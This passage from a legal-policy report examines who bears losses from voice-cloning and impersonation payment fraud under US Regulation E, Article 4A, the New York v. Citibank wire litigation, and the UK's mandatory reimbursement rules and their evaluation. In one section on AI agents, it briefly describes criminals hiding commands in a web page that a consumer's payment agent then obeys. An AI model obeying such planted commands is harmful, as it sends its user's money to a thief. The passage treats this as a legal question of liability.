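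This test will often go against the buyer when the fraud depends on a cloned voice. A supplier can protect its email but can't keep its account manager's voice private, whereas the buyer can call the supplier's number on file before changing any bank details. The buyer has a stronger case if the criminal got the invoice number and amount from the supplier's hacked email, or if the supplier knew that someone was imitating its staff and didn't warn the buyer. A contract can settle much of this beforehand, for example by providing that new bank details take effect only after the buyer has called that number to confirm them.

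### Can the company recover from the employee?

Employees owe their employer reasonable care, so the company could in principle sue the clerk. But she is unlikely to have $200,000, and several states restrict wage deductions for such losses. She would also have a decent defense if nobody had trained her to expect cloned voices or given her a way to question an executive's order. In Scotland, Peebles Media Group sued a former employee for about £108,000 after she paid criminals posing as her boss. The company lost the case in 2019.

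Fideuram's chairman resigned on March 12, officially for personal reasons. Prosecutors are not investigating him, and the bank has apparently taken no action against him, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). A company that threatens to make employees repay the money may increase its losses. A clerk who begins to doubt the call an hour after sending the money is best placed to start a recall, but she is less likely to speak up immediately if she could lose her job and savings.

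## Who pays when the victim is a US consumer?

In Cases C and D, a consumer is deceived by a cloned voice and loses $5,000. In Case C, the caller pretends to be from her bank, gets her to read out a one-time code, and uses it to transfer her money. In Case D, the caller pretends to be a relative who needs help, and she sends the money herself. Under federal law, the consumer in Case C normally gets back all but $50, while the consumer in Case D gets nothing back.

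The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers US consumers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E. The law applies to debit cards, cash machines, direct deposits, automated clearing house payments and payment apps such as Zelle, but only for accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. A bank can't use a good security procedure as a defense under Regulation E, whereas a business's refund under Article 4A usually depends on its bank's procedure.

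### What is an unauthorized transfer?

Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. The caller in Case C had the right code, but the consumer never gave him authority to transfer her money. The bank has the burden of proof, as a federal trial judge explains in *People of the State of New York v. Citibank* (Oetken, 2025). A log of the correct code being entered doesn't show whether the consumer authorized the transfer, because an impostor's login produces the same log.

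The consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a Philadelphia Fed guide, explains the limits that apply when a criminal uses a lost or stolen "access device". That term includes codes as well as cards.

Suppose the impostor in Case C takes the $5,000 on a Monday and the consumer finds out on Tuesday. She has two business days, not counting Tuesday, to tell the bank. If she calls by the end of Thursday, she can lose at most $50.

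Now suppose the impostor takes another $2,000 on Friday and she doesn't call the bank until the following Monday. The bank can charge her up to $500, which is $50 from the first theft and $450 from the second. To charge her the $450, it has to prove that the second theft would not have happened if she had called on time. Without a second theft, she would owe no more than $50 despite the delay.

The last limit protects the bank when a customer doesn't report a theft that appears on her statement. If the bank sends her a statement on March 31 that shows the theft, she has 60 days, until May 30, to report it. After that she is liable without limit for new thefts until she reports, again only if the bank proves that a timely report would have prevented them. She does not become liable for the original $5,000. Regulation E extends these deadlines if she has a good reason for the delay, such as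 a hospital stay.

If the criminal didn't need an access device, for example because he debited the account using only its number, the consumer owes nothing for thefts up to the 60-day mark.

### Why carelessness does not raise the limit

A bank can't increase a consumer's share of the loss because she was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. The account agreement can't increase it either, though Benton notes that an agreement or state law can reduce it.

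A national commission recommended in 1977 that a consumer's liability depend on certain kinds of negligence, but Congress chose to base it on how quickly the consumer reports the problem. The consumer and the bank therefore don't have to argue about what a frightened person should have noticed during a phone call. Resolving that argument would often cost more than the $5,000 at stake. The rule also leaves most of the loss with the bank, which, unlike the consumer, can redesign the login.

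### Does reading out a code count as giving permission?

The bank's best argument in Case C is that the consumer furnished the code by reading it aloud. Under an exception in the Act, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer "furnished" the person who made it with the card or code, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

The official commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized when the criminal obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The exception for people to whom the consumer gave the device is meant for someone like a nephew who borrows the consumer's card with permission and then spends more than he was allowed to.

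The CFPB applied this to stolen codes in its 2021 FAQs, using the example of a caller who pretends to be from the bank and asks for a texted confirmation code. The Bureau withdrew dozens of other guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank might doubt how firmly it still holds its 2021 views. Case C should come out the same way without the FAQs, because they only applied the commentary, which is older and carries more weight in court.

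Small changes to the criminal's script can change who bears the loss. Sanchez-Adams, Saunders and Cotty describe the usual bank-impersonation scam in *Request for Information on Potential Actions to Address Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group for low-income consumers. A text message about a suspicious charge often comes before the call, and the median reported loss is $3,000. If the caller obtains the victim's code and moves the money, she has the protection of Case C. If he persuades her to move it herself to a "safe" account that he controls, she is in the position of Case D, even though the call, the voice and the lie are the same.

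### Why Case D gets no refund

In Case D the consumer started the transfer, so it falls outside the definition. The bank has no duty to refund her under Regulation E and can close her complaint once it establishes that she sent the payment.

She can still sue the bank under state law for ignoring warning signs, but results vary. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a Texan's suit over nearly $4 million he lost from family trusts in an online romance scam, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. A month later a state judge allowed Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, to pursue a suit over $390,000 he lost in a scam involving gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, according to *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026). The ruling does not decide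 whether PNC owes Maas anything.

Few people would bring such a suit over $5,000, since the lawyer would cost more than the loss. Claims under the Act are more practical for small sums because a bank that loses may have to pay damages and the consumer's legal fees.

### Does the Act cover wire transfers?

The consumer in Case C could lose her protection if the impostor sent the money by wire. Wires are common in account takeovers, according to the FBI. The Act excludes certain transfers that banks make over networks such as Fedwire and CHIPS, and banks have long understood this to put consumer wires under Article 4A instead.

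She fares much worse under Article 4A. If the bank's procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, she bears the loss unless she can prove that the criminal did not get his information from a source she controlled. She can't, because she read him the code. She loses $5,000 instead of $50 because of the payment method the criminal chose.

Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), which covers consumers and small businesses, shows how rules written for businesses reach ordinary customers. Customers agree that the bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable and that by not using its mobile app they are declining an additional procedure. That second term looks like an attempt to use Article 4A's rule on refused procedures. Customers also accept responsibility, "to the fullest extent permitted by law", for transfer requests in their name,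 "whether or not authorized", if Citibank acted in good faith and followed the agreement.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank in January 2024 on behalf of customers who had lost money this way. According to her complaint, Citibank told victims to visit a branch and sign a notarized affidavit before it would investigate, then used details in the affidavits to deny their claims. Citibank asked the court to dismiss the case, but in January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken refused to dismiss the main claim, which raised a question he believed no court had decided.

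#### New York's reading

New York treats the steps of an online wire as separate transfers. On this view, the Act excludes only the payment between the banks and still covers the electronically ordered debit from the consumer's account, whether she or a criminal posing as her placed the order.

Oetken agreed, mainly because of the exclusion's wording. It covers a "transfer" made "by a financial institution on behalf of a consumer", using a service that "transfers" funds held at banks. Only banks can use such a service, so the second "transfers" must mean bank-to-bank payments, and he gave the first "transfer" the same meaning. A criminal's order is also not something a bank does on a consumer's behalf.

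Oetken found Citibank's alternative hard to apply. If a wire transfer is one transaction from beginning to end, a court has to decide where it begins. He asked whether a person who gives a roommate cash so the roommate can wire the rent has already made part of a wire transfer. Regulation E has a heading that exempts "wire transfers", but he held that the statute controls.

#### Citibank's reading

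*Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, summarizes Citibank's arguments on appeal. Citibank argues that a transfer of funds ordinarily means the whole movement of money from sender to recipient, and that the Act treats card purchases and cash withdrawals as single transfers. It also cites decades of guidance from federal regulators that placed consumer wires under Article 4A.

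A stronger argument is that New York's reading makes the exclusion redundant, because payments between banks do not touch consumer accounts and the Act would not have covered them anyway. Oetken answered that in 1978 a customer would have ordered a wire in person at a branch, and that Congress may have wanted to ensure that the Act did not cover the electronic payment that followed. He added that drafters sometimes include unnecessary words out of caution. That is possible, but it is an odd reading of an exclusion that expressly mentions consumers.

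Citibank also notes that in 2010 Congress extended some of the Act's protections to remittances, which are transfers that consumers send abroad. Congress would have had less reason to do so if the Act already covered most consumer wires. Oetken gave little weight to what Congress did 30 years after the Act.

Both readings are plausible, and courts are split. A federal judge in South Carolina followed Oetken in 2025. In March 2026 a California judge declined to follow him in *Jung v. Discover Bank*, reasoning in part that New York's theory makes the exclusion pointless. Two federal appeals courts had earlier treated wires as exempt without considering New York's argument.

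#### Transfers between the customer's own accounts

New York also has a narrower claim that could survive if it loses on wires. Criminals often move a victim's savings into her checking account at the same bank so they can steal everything with one wire. Those internal transfers don't use a wire network. Citibank argued that they are not unauthorized because the customer "benefits" from them, since she still has the same amount of money afterward.

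Oetken rejected this. Moving a customer's savings to where a thief can reach them does not benefit the customer, and he held that the claim could proceed if the customer didn't know about the transfer and it made a later theft easier. A Colorado judge has since agreed. The holding would help only victims whose money was spread over several accounts, and Citibank is challenging it on appeal too.

#### The appeal

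The Second Circuit agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal before the case went any further, as Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025) reports. It heard argument on April 6, 2026. Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026) reports that the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank's position, although questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the outcome. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) expected a ruling before the end of the year, but none appears to have been published by early December.

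| How the $5,000 leaves | Case C: impostor sends it | Case D: consumer sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Zelle or automated clearing house | Consumer loses at most $50 if she reports promptly | Consumer loses $5,000 |
| Online wire, if New York wins | Consumer loses at most $50 if she reports promptly | Consumer loses $5,000 |
| Online wire, if Citibank wins | Consumer probably loses $5,000 | Consumer loses $5,000 |

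A win for New York would not help the consumer in Case D, because she would still have started the transfer herself.

### Can the payment network be liable?

New York has a second case that might reach Case D by another route. It is suing Early Warning Services, the bank-owned company that operates Zelle, for enabling more than $1 billion in scams. The CFPB brought a similar case in December 2024 and dropped it in March 2025. New York sued that August.

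In July 2026 a New York state judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Pape's *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (2026). The state accuses Early Warning of allowing fraud to "fester" on Zelle, according to Law360's *New York AG's Zelle Fraud Suit May Proceed, Judge Rules*. At this stage the judge decides only whether the state would have a valid claim if its allegations were true, not whether Early Warning did anything wrong.

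The claim concerns how the company ran the network, so it doesn't depend on whether each payment was unauthorized or induced. New York law lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated fraud or illegality. If the state wins, victims of induced payments could recover money that Regulation E does not provide. But such a suit compensates people years after the event, whereas a refund rule establishes what a bank owes when the customer complains.

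### Should induced payments count as unauthorized?

The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, introduced in 2024 by Representative Maxine Waters and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren, would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's protection to payments that criminals trick consumers into making. It would have split the cost between the payer's bank and the payee's bank. That Congress did not pass it. Oetken mentions recent failed attempts to delete the wire exclusion, which banks cite as a sign that lawmakers believe the exclusion covers consumer wires.

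The NCLC argued for such a change in its September 2025 comments to three federal banking regulators, saying that payment systems will do more to prevent fraud if they are responsible for the fraud that takes place on them. It supports teaching consumers about scams but expects little from that alone, because criminals invent a new scheme as soon as people learn about the old one. Voice cloning strengthens that point by making the old advice to listen for something odd in the caller's voice much less useful.

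The group also wants regulators to focus more on the payee's bank. One criminal's account often receives money from many unrelated victims at different banks, but banks' form for reporting suspicious activity has no proper place for an account at another bank. The payer's bank has to describe it in a free-text section, which makes it hard for investigators to find the account that connects the cases. Fixing the form would be cheap and wouldn't require deciding who should bear the loss.

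Older adults who each lost more than $100,000 to impersonation scams lost a combined $445 million in 2024, up from $55 million in 2020, according to FTC figures that the NCLC cites.

Banks oppose even the smaller step of covering unauthorized wires. The American Bankers Association joined other groups in asking the Second Circuit to reverse Oetken's ruling, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025) reports. According to the trade news site Payments Dive, banks say applying the Act to wires could require costly changes or lead them to restrict consumers' access to online wires. They also argue that wires work because they are fast and final, and that long investigations and reversals would undermine that.

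These objections would apply more strongly to induced payments. In Case C, a bank can respond to losses by replacing texted codes with something harder to steal. In Case D, the real customer logs in from her usual phone and approves the payment, so the bank can react only to signs such as a new payee or an unusual amount, which many honest payments also show. A refund rule would also be easier to abuse. A customer could send $5,000 to a friend and claim that a cloned voice had deceived her, and the bank would have no recording of the call. Banks also warn that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Britain's experience since 2024 helps to test that claim.

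The current line is still hard to defend as fair. The consumer in Case C gets a refund even though she ignored a warning that most banks print next to the code. If anything, she was more careless than the consumer in Case D, who believed she was hearing her own relative and gets no refund. The best justification is that banks can prevent the fraud in Case C more easily. But that is a better argument for giving banks a smaller share of the loss in Case D, as the split in the 2024 bill would, than for giving them none.

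### What if the impostor fools the consumer's AI agent?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, such as paying bills from a bank account. Suppose a consumer tells her agent to pay her electricity bill, usually about $200. An impostor contacts the agent using a cloned voice or a forged message from the utility, and the agent sends him $5,000.

Regulation E was written with people in mind, not AI agents, and its text supports arguments on both sides. The bank can argue that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so the consumer made the payment herself and this is Case D. Or it can argue that she furnished the agent with access to her account. Under the commentary, a consumer who gives someone her card remains liable when that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized.

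The consumer can reply that the furnishing exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. But an unauthorized transfer also has to be started by a *person* other than the consumer, so if the agent doesn't count as a person, she has to show that the impostor started the transfer.

That argument is strongest when the criminal effectively takes control of the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent then obeys, because this is much like a thief using a stolen code. It is weaker when the agent believes a false invoice, as a human bookkeeper might. If the agent instead gives away her login details and the criminal makes the payment himself, the case is very close to Case C, and she should normally get a refund.

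A court could also treat the company running the agent as the "person" she furnished with access. The bank would then have a good defense, and she would have to try to recover her money from that company.

Banks are trying to settle the matter by contract. Since November 2026, Citibank's terms have treated an AI agent's instructions as authorized by the customer even if they conflict with her own, and the bank disclaims any duty to investigate. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) provides that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Truist is more cautious and has not approved any AI agent. Its *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, effective in January 2027, lets the bank treat an agent's instructions as authorized, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes her credentials or tells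 the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

Truist's qualification matters because the Act voids any contract term that waives a consumer's rights under it. If a court decides that the $5,000 payment was unauthorized, the bank can't rely on a clause that calls it authorized, or use one to escape its duty to investigate. The clauses are more useful to banks where the law is unclear, and they may persuade customers not to complain.

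No court appears to have ruled on these questions. A law firm note, Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warns that banks may be insuring customers against mistakes by the customers' AI agents without realizing it. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong because of an agent, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Large banks have moved to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether banks' new terms unfairly shift these losses to customers.

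## What happened when the UK made banks refund deceived customers?

Since October 2024, the reimbursement requirement has made UK banks refund most consumers for induced payments, with the payer's and payee's banks sharing the cost. The consumer in Case D, who loses all of her $5,000 under American federal law, would recover nearly all of it if she and the criminal both had British accounts. Before October 2024, she would have depended on her bank's goodwill, because British law left the loss with the person who ordered the payment.

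### Why Barclays owed Fiona Philipp no refund

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates, in two payments that the couple thought were going to "safe accounts". According to the UK Supreme Court's case page, the impostor claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, alongside the National Crime Agency. The couple ordered both payments in person at a branch, and Barclays phoned Mrs. Philipp each time to check, and she confirmed the payment. They went ahead even though a police officer had visited them at home to warn them, according to the law firm Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023).

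Barclays' callbacks reached the real customer, but she wanted to pay. A callback does little for a customer who believes the lie.

Mrs. Philipp argued that a bank should not carry out an order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A bank makes payments as its customer's agent, and if the account has enough money in it, the bank must carry out a genuine order promptly, whether or not the payment is wise. A bank that refused a clear order would breach the contract, unless the contract allowed it to refuse. The judges noted that a bank could agree not to make payments it had reason to think were the result of a trick, but Barclays' standard terms contained no such promise.

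Mrs. Philipp relied on a line of cases named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, in which a customer's agent, such as a company director, orders a payment in order to steal from the customer. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must make inquiries before it pays. The Supreme Court explained these cases on the basis that a customer who lets an agent make payments does not authorize the agent to commit fraud. Mrs. Philipp had given the orders herself, so her authority was not in doubt.

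The *Quincecare* cases probably don't help the company in Case B either, because its clerk is an honest agent doing what she believes the chief executive wants. The company would have a better claim if the clerk were working with the impostor and the bank had reason to suspect it.

The court let Mrs. Philipp continue with one claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money. It did not decide whether a bank owes its customer a duty to try.

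The judges regarded the wider issue of refunds as social policy, which regulators, the government and ultimately Parliament should decide. Two weeks before the judgment, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 had become law, requiring the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the UK's payment networks, to introduce mandatory refunds. These refunds would not have helped Mrs. Philipp, because her money went abroad.

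### Refunds under the voluntary code

Many banks were already refunding customers by choice. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to the regulator in 2016, and a voluntary code followed in 2019, according to Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Banks that signed the code agreed to refund customers who were not to blame. By 2022 it covered around 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the regulator. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Other firms refunded 17%, or 48% if TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, is included.

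In the last nine months before refunds became mandatory, the share of losses that victims got back varied widely by bank. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) shows that Nationwide refunded 85% of its customers' losses and Danske Bank 24%. The 14 largest banking groups together refunded 60%.

The payee's bank usually paid nothing, even though criminals used its accounts. Firms outside the 14 largest groups received 19% of consumer payments by value but 34% of the money lost to these scams. At one of them, Guavapay, nearly 11% of incoming payments were fraudulent, and the FCA ordered it to stop taking on new customers.

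### What the requirement covers

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the rules, which apply to payments made since October 7, 2024. They protect individuals, small charities and microenterprises. Frontier Economics explains that a microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The payment must go from one UK account to another through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant-payment network, or CHAPS, its network for large urgent payments.

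The payer's bank decides the claim and normally has five business days to refund the customer. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. It can then collect half of the refund from the payee's bank, whether or not either bank did anything wrong. The regulator makes the payee's bank contribute because that bank provides the account the criminal uses, and because the regulator wanted to give such banks a financial reason to look for fraud.

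Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and the payer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. The regulator originally planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Ramsey. The lower cap affects few victims, since more than 99% of eligible claims are below £85,000.

The payer's bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Under what the regulator calls the "consumer standard of caution", a customer must:

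- pay attention to a specific warning, from the bank or the authorities, that the payment is likely to be a scam
- report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment
- answer the bank's reasonable requests for information
- agree to a police report, or make one, if the bank asks

To refuse a refund over these duties, the bank has to prove "a significant degree of carelessness", and it can't use its terms and conditions to move that burden onto the customer. It also can't apply the standard or the excess to a vulnerable customer, meaning someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The bank judges vulnerability claim by claim, and a customer's vulnerability can be temporary.

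The requirement does not cover payments to foreign accounts or disputes with genuine suppliers over bad work. It also excludes a customer's transfer to her own account at a crypto exchange, even if she then sends the cryptocurrency to a criminal.

A customer whose bank rejects her claim can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that decides what is fair and reasonable. If the ombudsman or a court later makes the customer's bank pay, it cannot collect half from the payee's bank. This gives the customer's bank a reason to accept doubtful claims.

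### Cases B and D in Britain

Suppose Cases B and D happen in Britain, with the same sums in pounds.

| Case | Required refund | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| D, bank deducts the full excess | £4,900 | Each bank £2,450, consumer £100 |
| D, bank waives the excess | £5,000 | Payer's bank £2,550, payee's bank £2,450 |
| D, money goes to a foreign account | None | Consumer £5,000 |
| B, company has ten or more staff | None | Company £200,000 |
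| B, company is a microenterprise | Up to £85,000 | Each bank up to £42,500, company at least £115,000 |

The payer's bank in Case D would struggle to prove gross negligence, because the consumer believed she was hearing her own relative. A standard warning on the payment screen would not count against her, because the rules require a warning specific to the payment that clearly assesses how likely it is to be a scam. The bank would have a better argument if an employee had told her that the payment was almost certainly fraudulent, but she could still argue that fear for her relative had made her temporarily vulnerable.

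The requirement does not cover Case C, in which the criminal uses the consumer's code to send the money himself. That payment may qualify for a refund as unauthorized under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. An American consumer's refund can depend on whether the criminal takes the money himself or persuades her to move it, but a British consumer has some protection either way. The criminal's choice of destination matters more in Britain, because the requirement does not apply if he directs the money to Dubai. It also does not apply if he asks for cash, as Sharon Brightwell's impostor did in Florida.

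For most companies in Case B, British law reaches the same result as Article 4A.

### What the evaluators measured

The regulator hired Frontier Economics to evaluate the requirement's first year, and the results came out in July 2026. The evaluation used monthly data from 23 firms, which had to supply it and together handle 95% of Faster Payments, as well as 15 survey responses and 25 interviews with banks, consumer groups and others.

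The evaluators compared October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023. They treated the nine months in between as a transition, because firms knew the final rules by December 2023 and may have started preparing. Victims often report scams late, so the loss figures include only scams reported within six months, which made up about 80% of losses in the earlier period. Many investment scams take longer to come to light, so the evaluators drew no conclusions about those.

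Scam losses were 21% lower under the refund requirement, after adjusting for the usual summer peak, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent through Faster Payments. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, instead reported that losses from induced payments rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluators counted it when the payment happened. Investment fraud rose 40% in UK Finance's figures, and many of those victims probably paid before October 2024. The evaluators found that the two sets of data broadly agree when both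 use claim dates and exclude investment scams.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison excludes some of the largest losses. Nobody will know for some time whether investment fraud has also fallen.

### Did the requirement cause the fall?

The requirement applied to every firm from the same day, so the evaluation had no control group and the evaluators had to infer what caused the changes they measured.

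Their best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose reduced their fraud rates the most. The five firms that had been receiving the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had been receiving the least cut theirs by at most 23%. The pattern was similar for payments that firms' own customers were deceived into sending, where the five worst firms cut their rates by between 43% and 88%.

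The interviews also suggest that the new liability led firms to improve their fraud controls. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said the liability prompted its chief executive to lead a review of those controls. The firm installed machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had signed the code mostly described smaller changes. But they had not previously paid when accounts they held received stolen money, and one said that without the new liability it would not have made a major change to its controls on mule accounts at that time.

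Other explanations are possible. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next, even if nobody intervenes. The FCA was also putting pressure on firms with weak controls. Frontier Economics notes that in October 2024, the month the requirement began, more firms had to start checking that a payee's name matched the account, and a new law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

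The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the refund requirement reduced losses. At the 14 largest banking groups, losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, months before the requirement took effect. Banks may have been preparing for it, but a decline that had begun for other reasons would look the same in the data.

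The requirement probably caused a substantial part of the fall, particularly at payees' banks, which previously had little financial reason to look for money mules. But the £73 million is the whole change since 2023. The requirement's effect could be smaller, though the evaluators believe it is larger because fraud might otherwise have grown.

### Who gets a refund now?

Banks refunded 65% of losses under the requirement, up from 54%, an increase worth about £39 million a year to customers. Rates still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms. Some of that gap comes from inconsistent record-keeping, and some from differences in how many customers fall for scams the rules exclude, such as those involving crypto exchanges.

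The rest comes from how banks apply the rules. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others never used that exception. Individual firms judged between 2% and 38% of their claimants to be vulnerable. Firms that had signed the old code charged the excess in 53% of cases, and the others in 93%.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher rate, with victims getting back 88% of their money, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 the rate was 89%, and banks refunded £72.6 million, the highest quarterly total so far. These percentages include only claims that qualify under the rules, whereas the 65% includes all confirmed scams, among them many that the rules exclude. The regulator has also given a rate of 97% for in-scope claims, which presumably ignores the excess and any loss above the cap. For a victim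 who doesn't yet know whether her claim qualifies, 65% is the most useful figure for judging her chance of getting her money back.

### Did refunds make customers careless?

British banks warned, as American banks do now, that guaranteed refunds would make people less careful. The evaluators found no evidence that this happened. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and the Payment Systems Regulator reports that 2% of claims failed for that reason in early 2026.

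These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the rejection rate depends on banks as well as customers. Firms told the evaluators that the exception is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless. If customers became more careless but banks still could not prove gross negligence, the rejection rate would hardly change.

A better reason to doubt that refunds changed behavior is that most people didn't know about them. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and only half of scam victims tried to get a refund. People can't take extra risks because of a rule they haven't heard of, so the first year is weak evidence of what will happen if the rule becomes well known.

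Even customers who expect a refund have reasons to be careful. A claimant can lose £100 and has to deal with the bank and perhaps the police, and 85% of victims in the regulator's survey reported long-term effects such as distress. It therefore seems unlikely that many people would knowingly risk a scam.

Customers could also invent a scam to claim a refund. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but that figure excludes false claims that succeeded. A few firms suspected that false claims were rising but could not prove it.

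### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

Consumers' losses on payments they were deceived into making to foreign accounts, which the refund requirement excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. These losses had been fairly stable between 2020 and 2023. Losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, along with crypto use in general.

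Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity to payments the rules don't cover. That would make sense, since banks now have more reason to watch domestic transfers, and a criminal who can persuade someone to pay can often persuade them to send the money abroad. But losses on foreign payments are counted by the date of the claim, so some of the 2025 losses may come from older scams, and the evaluators could not determine how much of the rise the requirement caused.

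The data behind the £73 million fall already include much of the crypto fraud, because many firms report payments to exchanges along with their other scams. Total losses fell even though these crypto losses grew, so losses on ordinary domestic payments must have fallen by more than £73 million.

### Were the benefits worth the cost?

Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year, most of it on detecting and preventing fraud and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. The total they paid in refunds did not change, because losses fell while banks refunded a larger share of them. Changes in individual firms' refund bills ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise, and one firm's increase equalled 2.6% of its revenue.

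The evaluators' calculation, in millions of pounds a year, has two stages:

| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses from scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Banks' new costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Estimated fall in losses from scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in losses to foreign accounts, if the requirement caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

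The table leaves out higher refunds because they move a loss from customers to banks without reducing it. The £18 million adjustment is based on the assumption that scams that are slow to surface fell as much as the others. The £39 million adjustment is based on the assumption that there would have been no additional foreign scams without the requirement, which is surely too pessimistic.

The calculation also leaves out effects that the evaluators could not price, including the distress victims were spared and the extra questions and delays some honest customers faced. The evaluators expect the true balance to be positive. Based on their numbers, the requirement seems to have roughly paid for itself in its first year, and its clearest effect seems to have been to move losses from victims to banks.

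### Does any of this apply to cloned voices?

The British data do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. The evaluators mention AI only as a reason why fraud might have grown without the requirement. UK Finance (2026) says that criminals use AI to industrialize their operations and tailor scams to their victims, but this general claim about their methods does not measure losses to cloned voices. Those losses could have risen in the year that total losses fell.

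Most of the scams in the data are also quite different from Cases B and D. In the Payment Systems Regulator's figures for 2024, 73% of cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. Fraud in which the criminal poses as a chief executive was too rare to appear on the charts, and the requirement excludes most companies anyway, so the evaluation offers almost no evidence on Case B. Phone calls and texts were the starting point for 12% of scams but 31% of the money lost, according to figures that Frontier Economics cites. Those calls include genuine human impostors as well as clones. (The requirement imposes no costs on the phone companies that carry them, or on the online platforms where most scams start.)

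The results probably apply in part to Case D. Banks responded to the requirement mainly by looking for unusual payments, holding them and finding mule accounts. Those controls don't depend on how the criminal deceived the customer, so they should work as well against an AI imitation of a relative as against a text message.

Several banks also have specialist staff phone customers to try to talk them out of a payment, which some call "breaking the spell". This is harder when the customer thinks she has just heard her daughter crying, or when the impostor has told her not to tell the bank what the money is for. It is harder still if criminals can clone the voices of bank staff, because a customer who has learned to distrust calls claiming to be from her bank may distrust real ones too.

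Cloning may also shift more of the loss to banks under the existing rules, because a better imitation makes it harder to call the customer grossly negligent.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance about customer caution, with decisions due in May 2027. It also planned to consult on yearly data about the platforms and services that criminals use to reach victims. Such data could show how many scams begin with a phone call, but not how many of those calls use synthetic voices, because most victims would not know.

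## How do other countries divide the loss?

In Case D, a criminal clones a relative's voice and persuades a consumer to send money. The consumer usually gets the money back in the UK but not in the US. The rules in the European Union, Singapore and Australia differ, but all three tie most refunds to a company's failure to take a required step against fraud. South Korea's government has proposed making financial firms pay even when they did nothing wrong.

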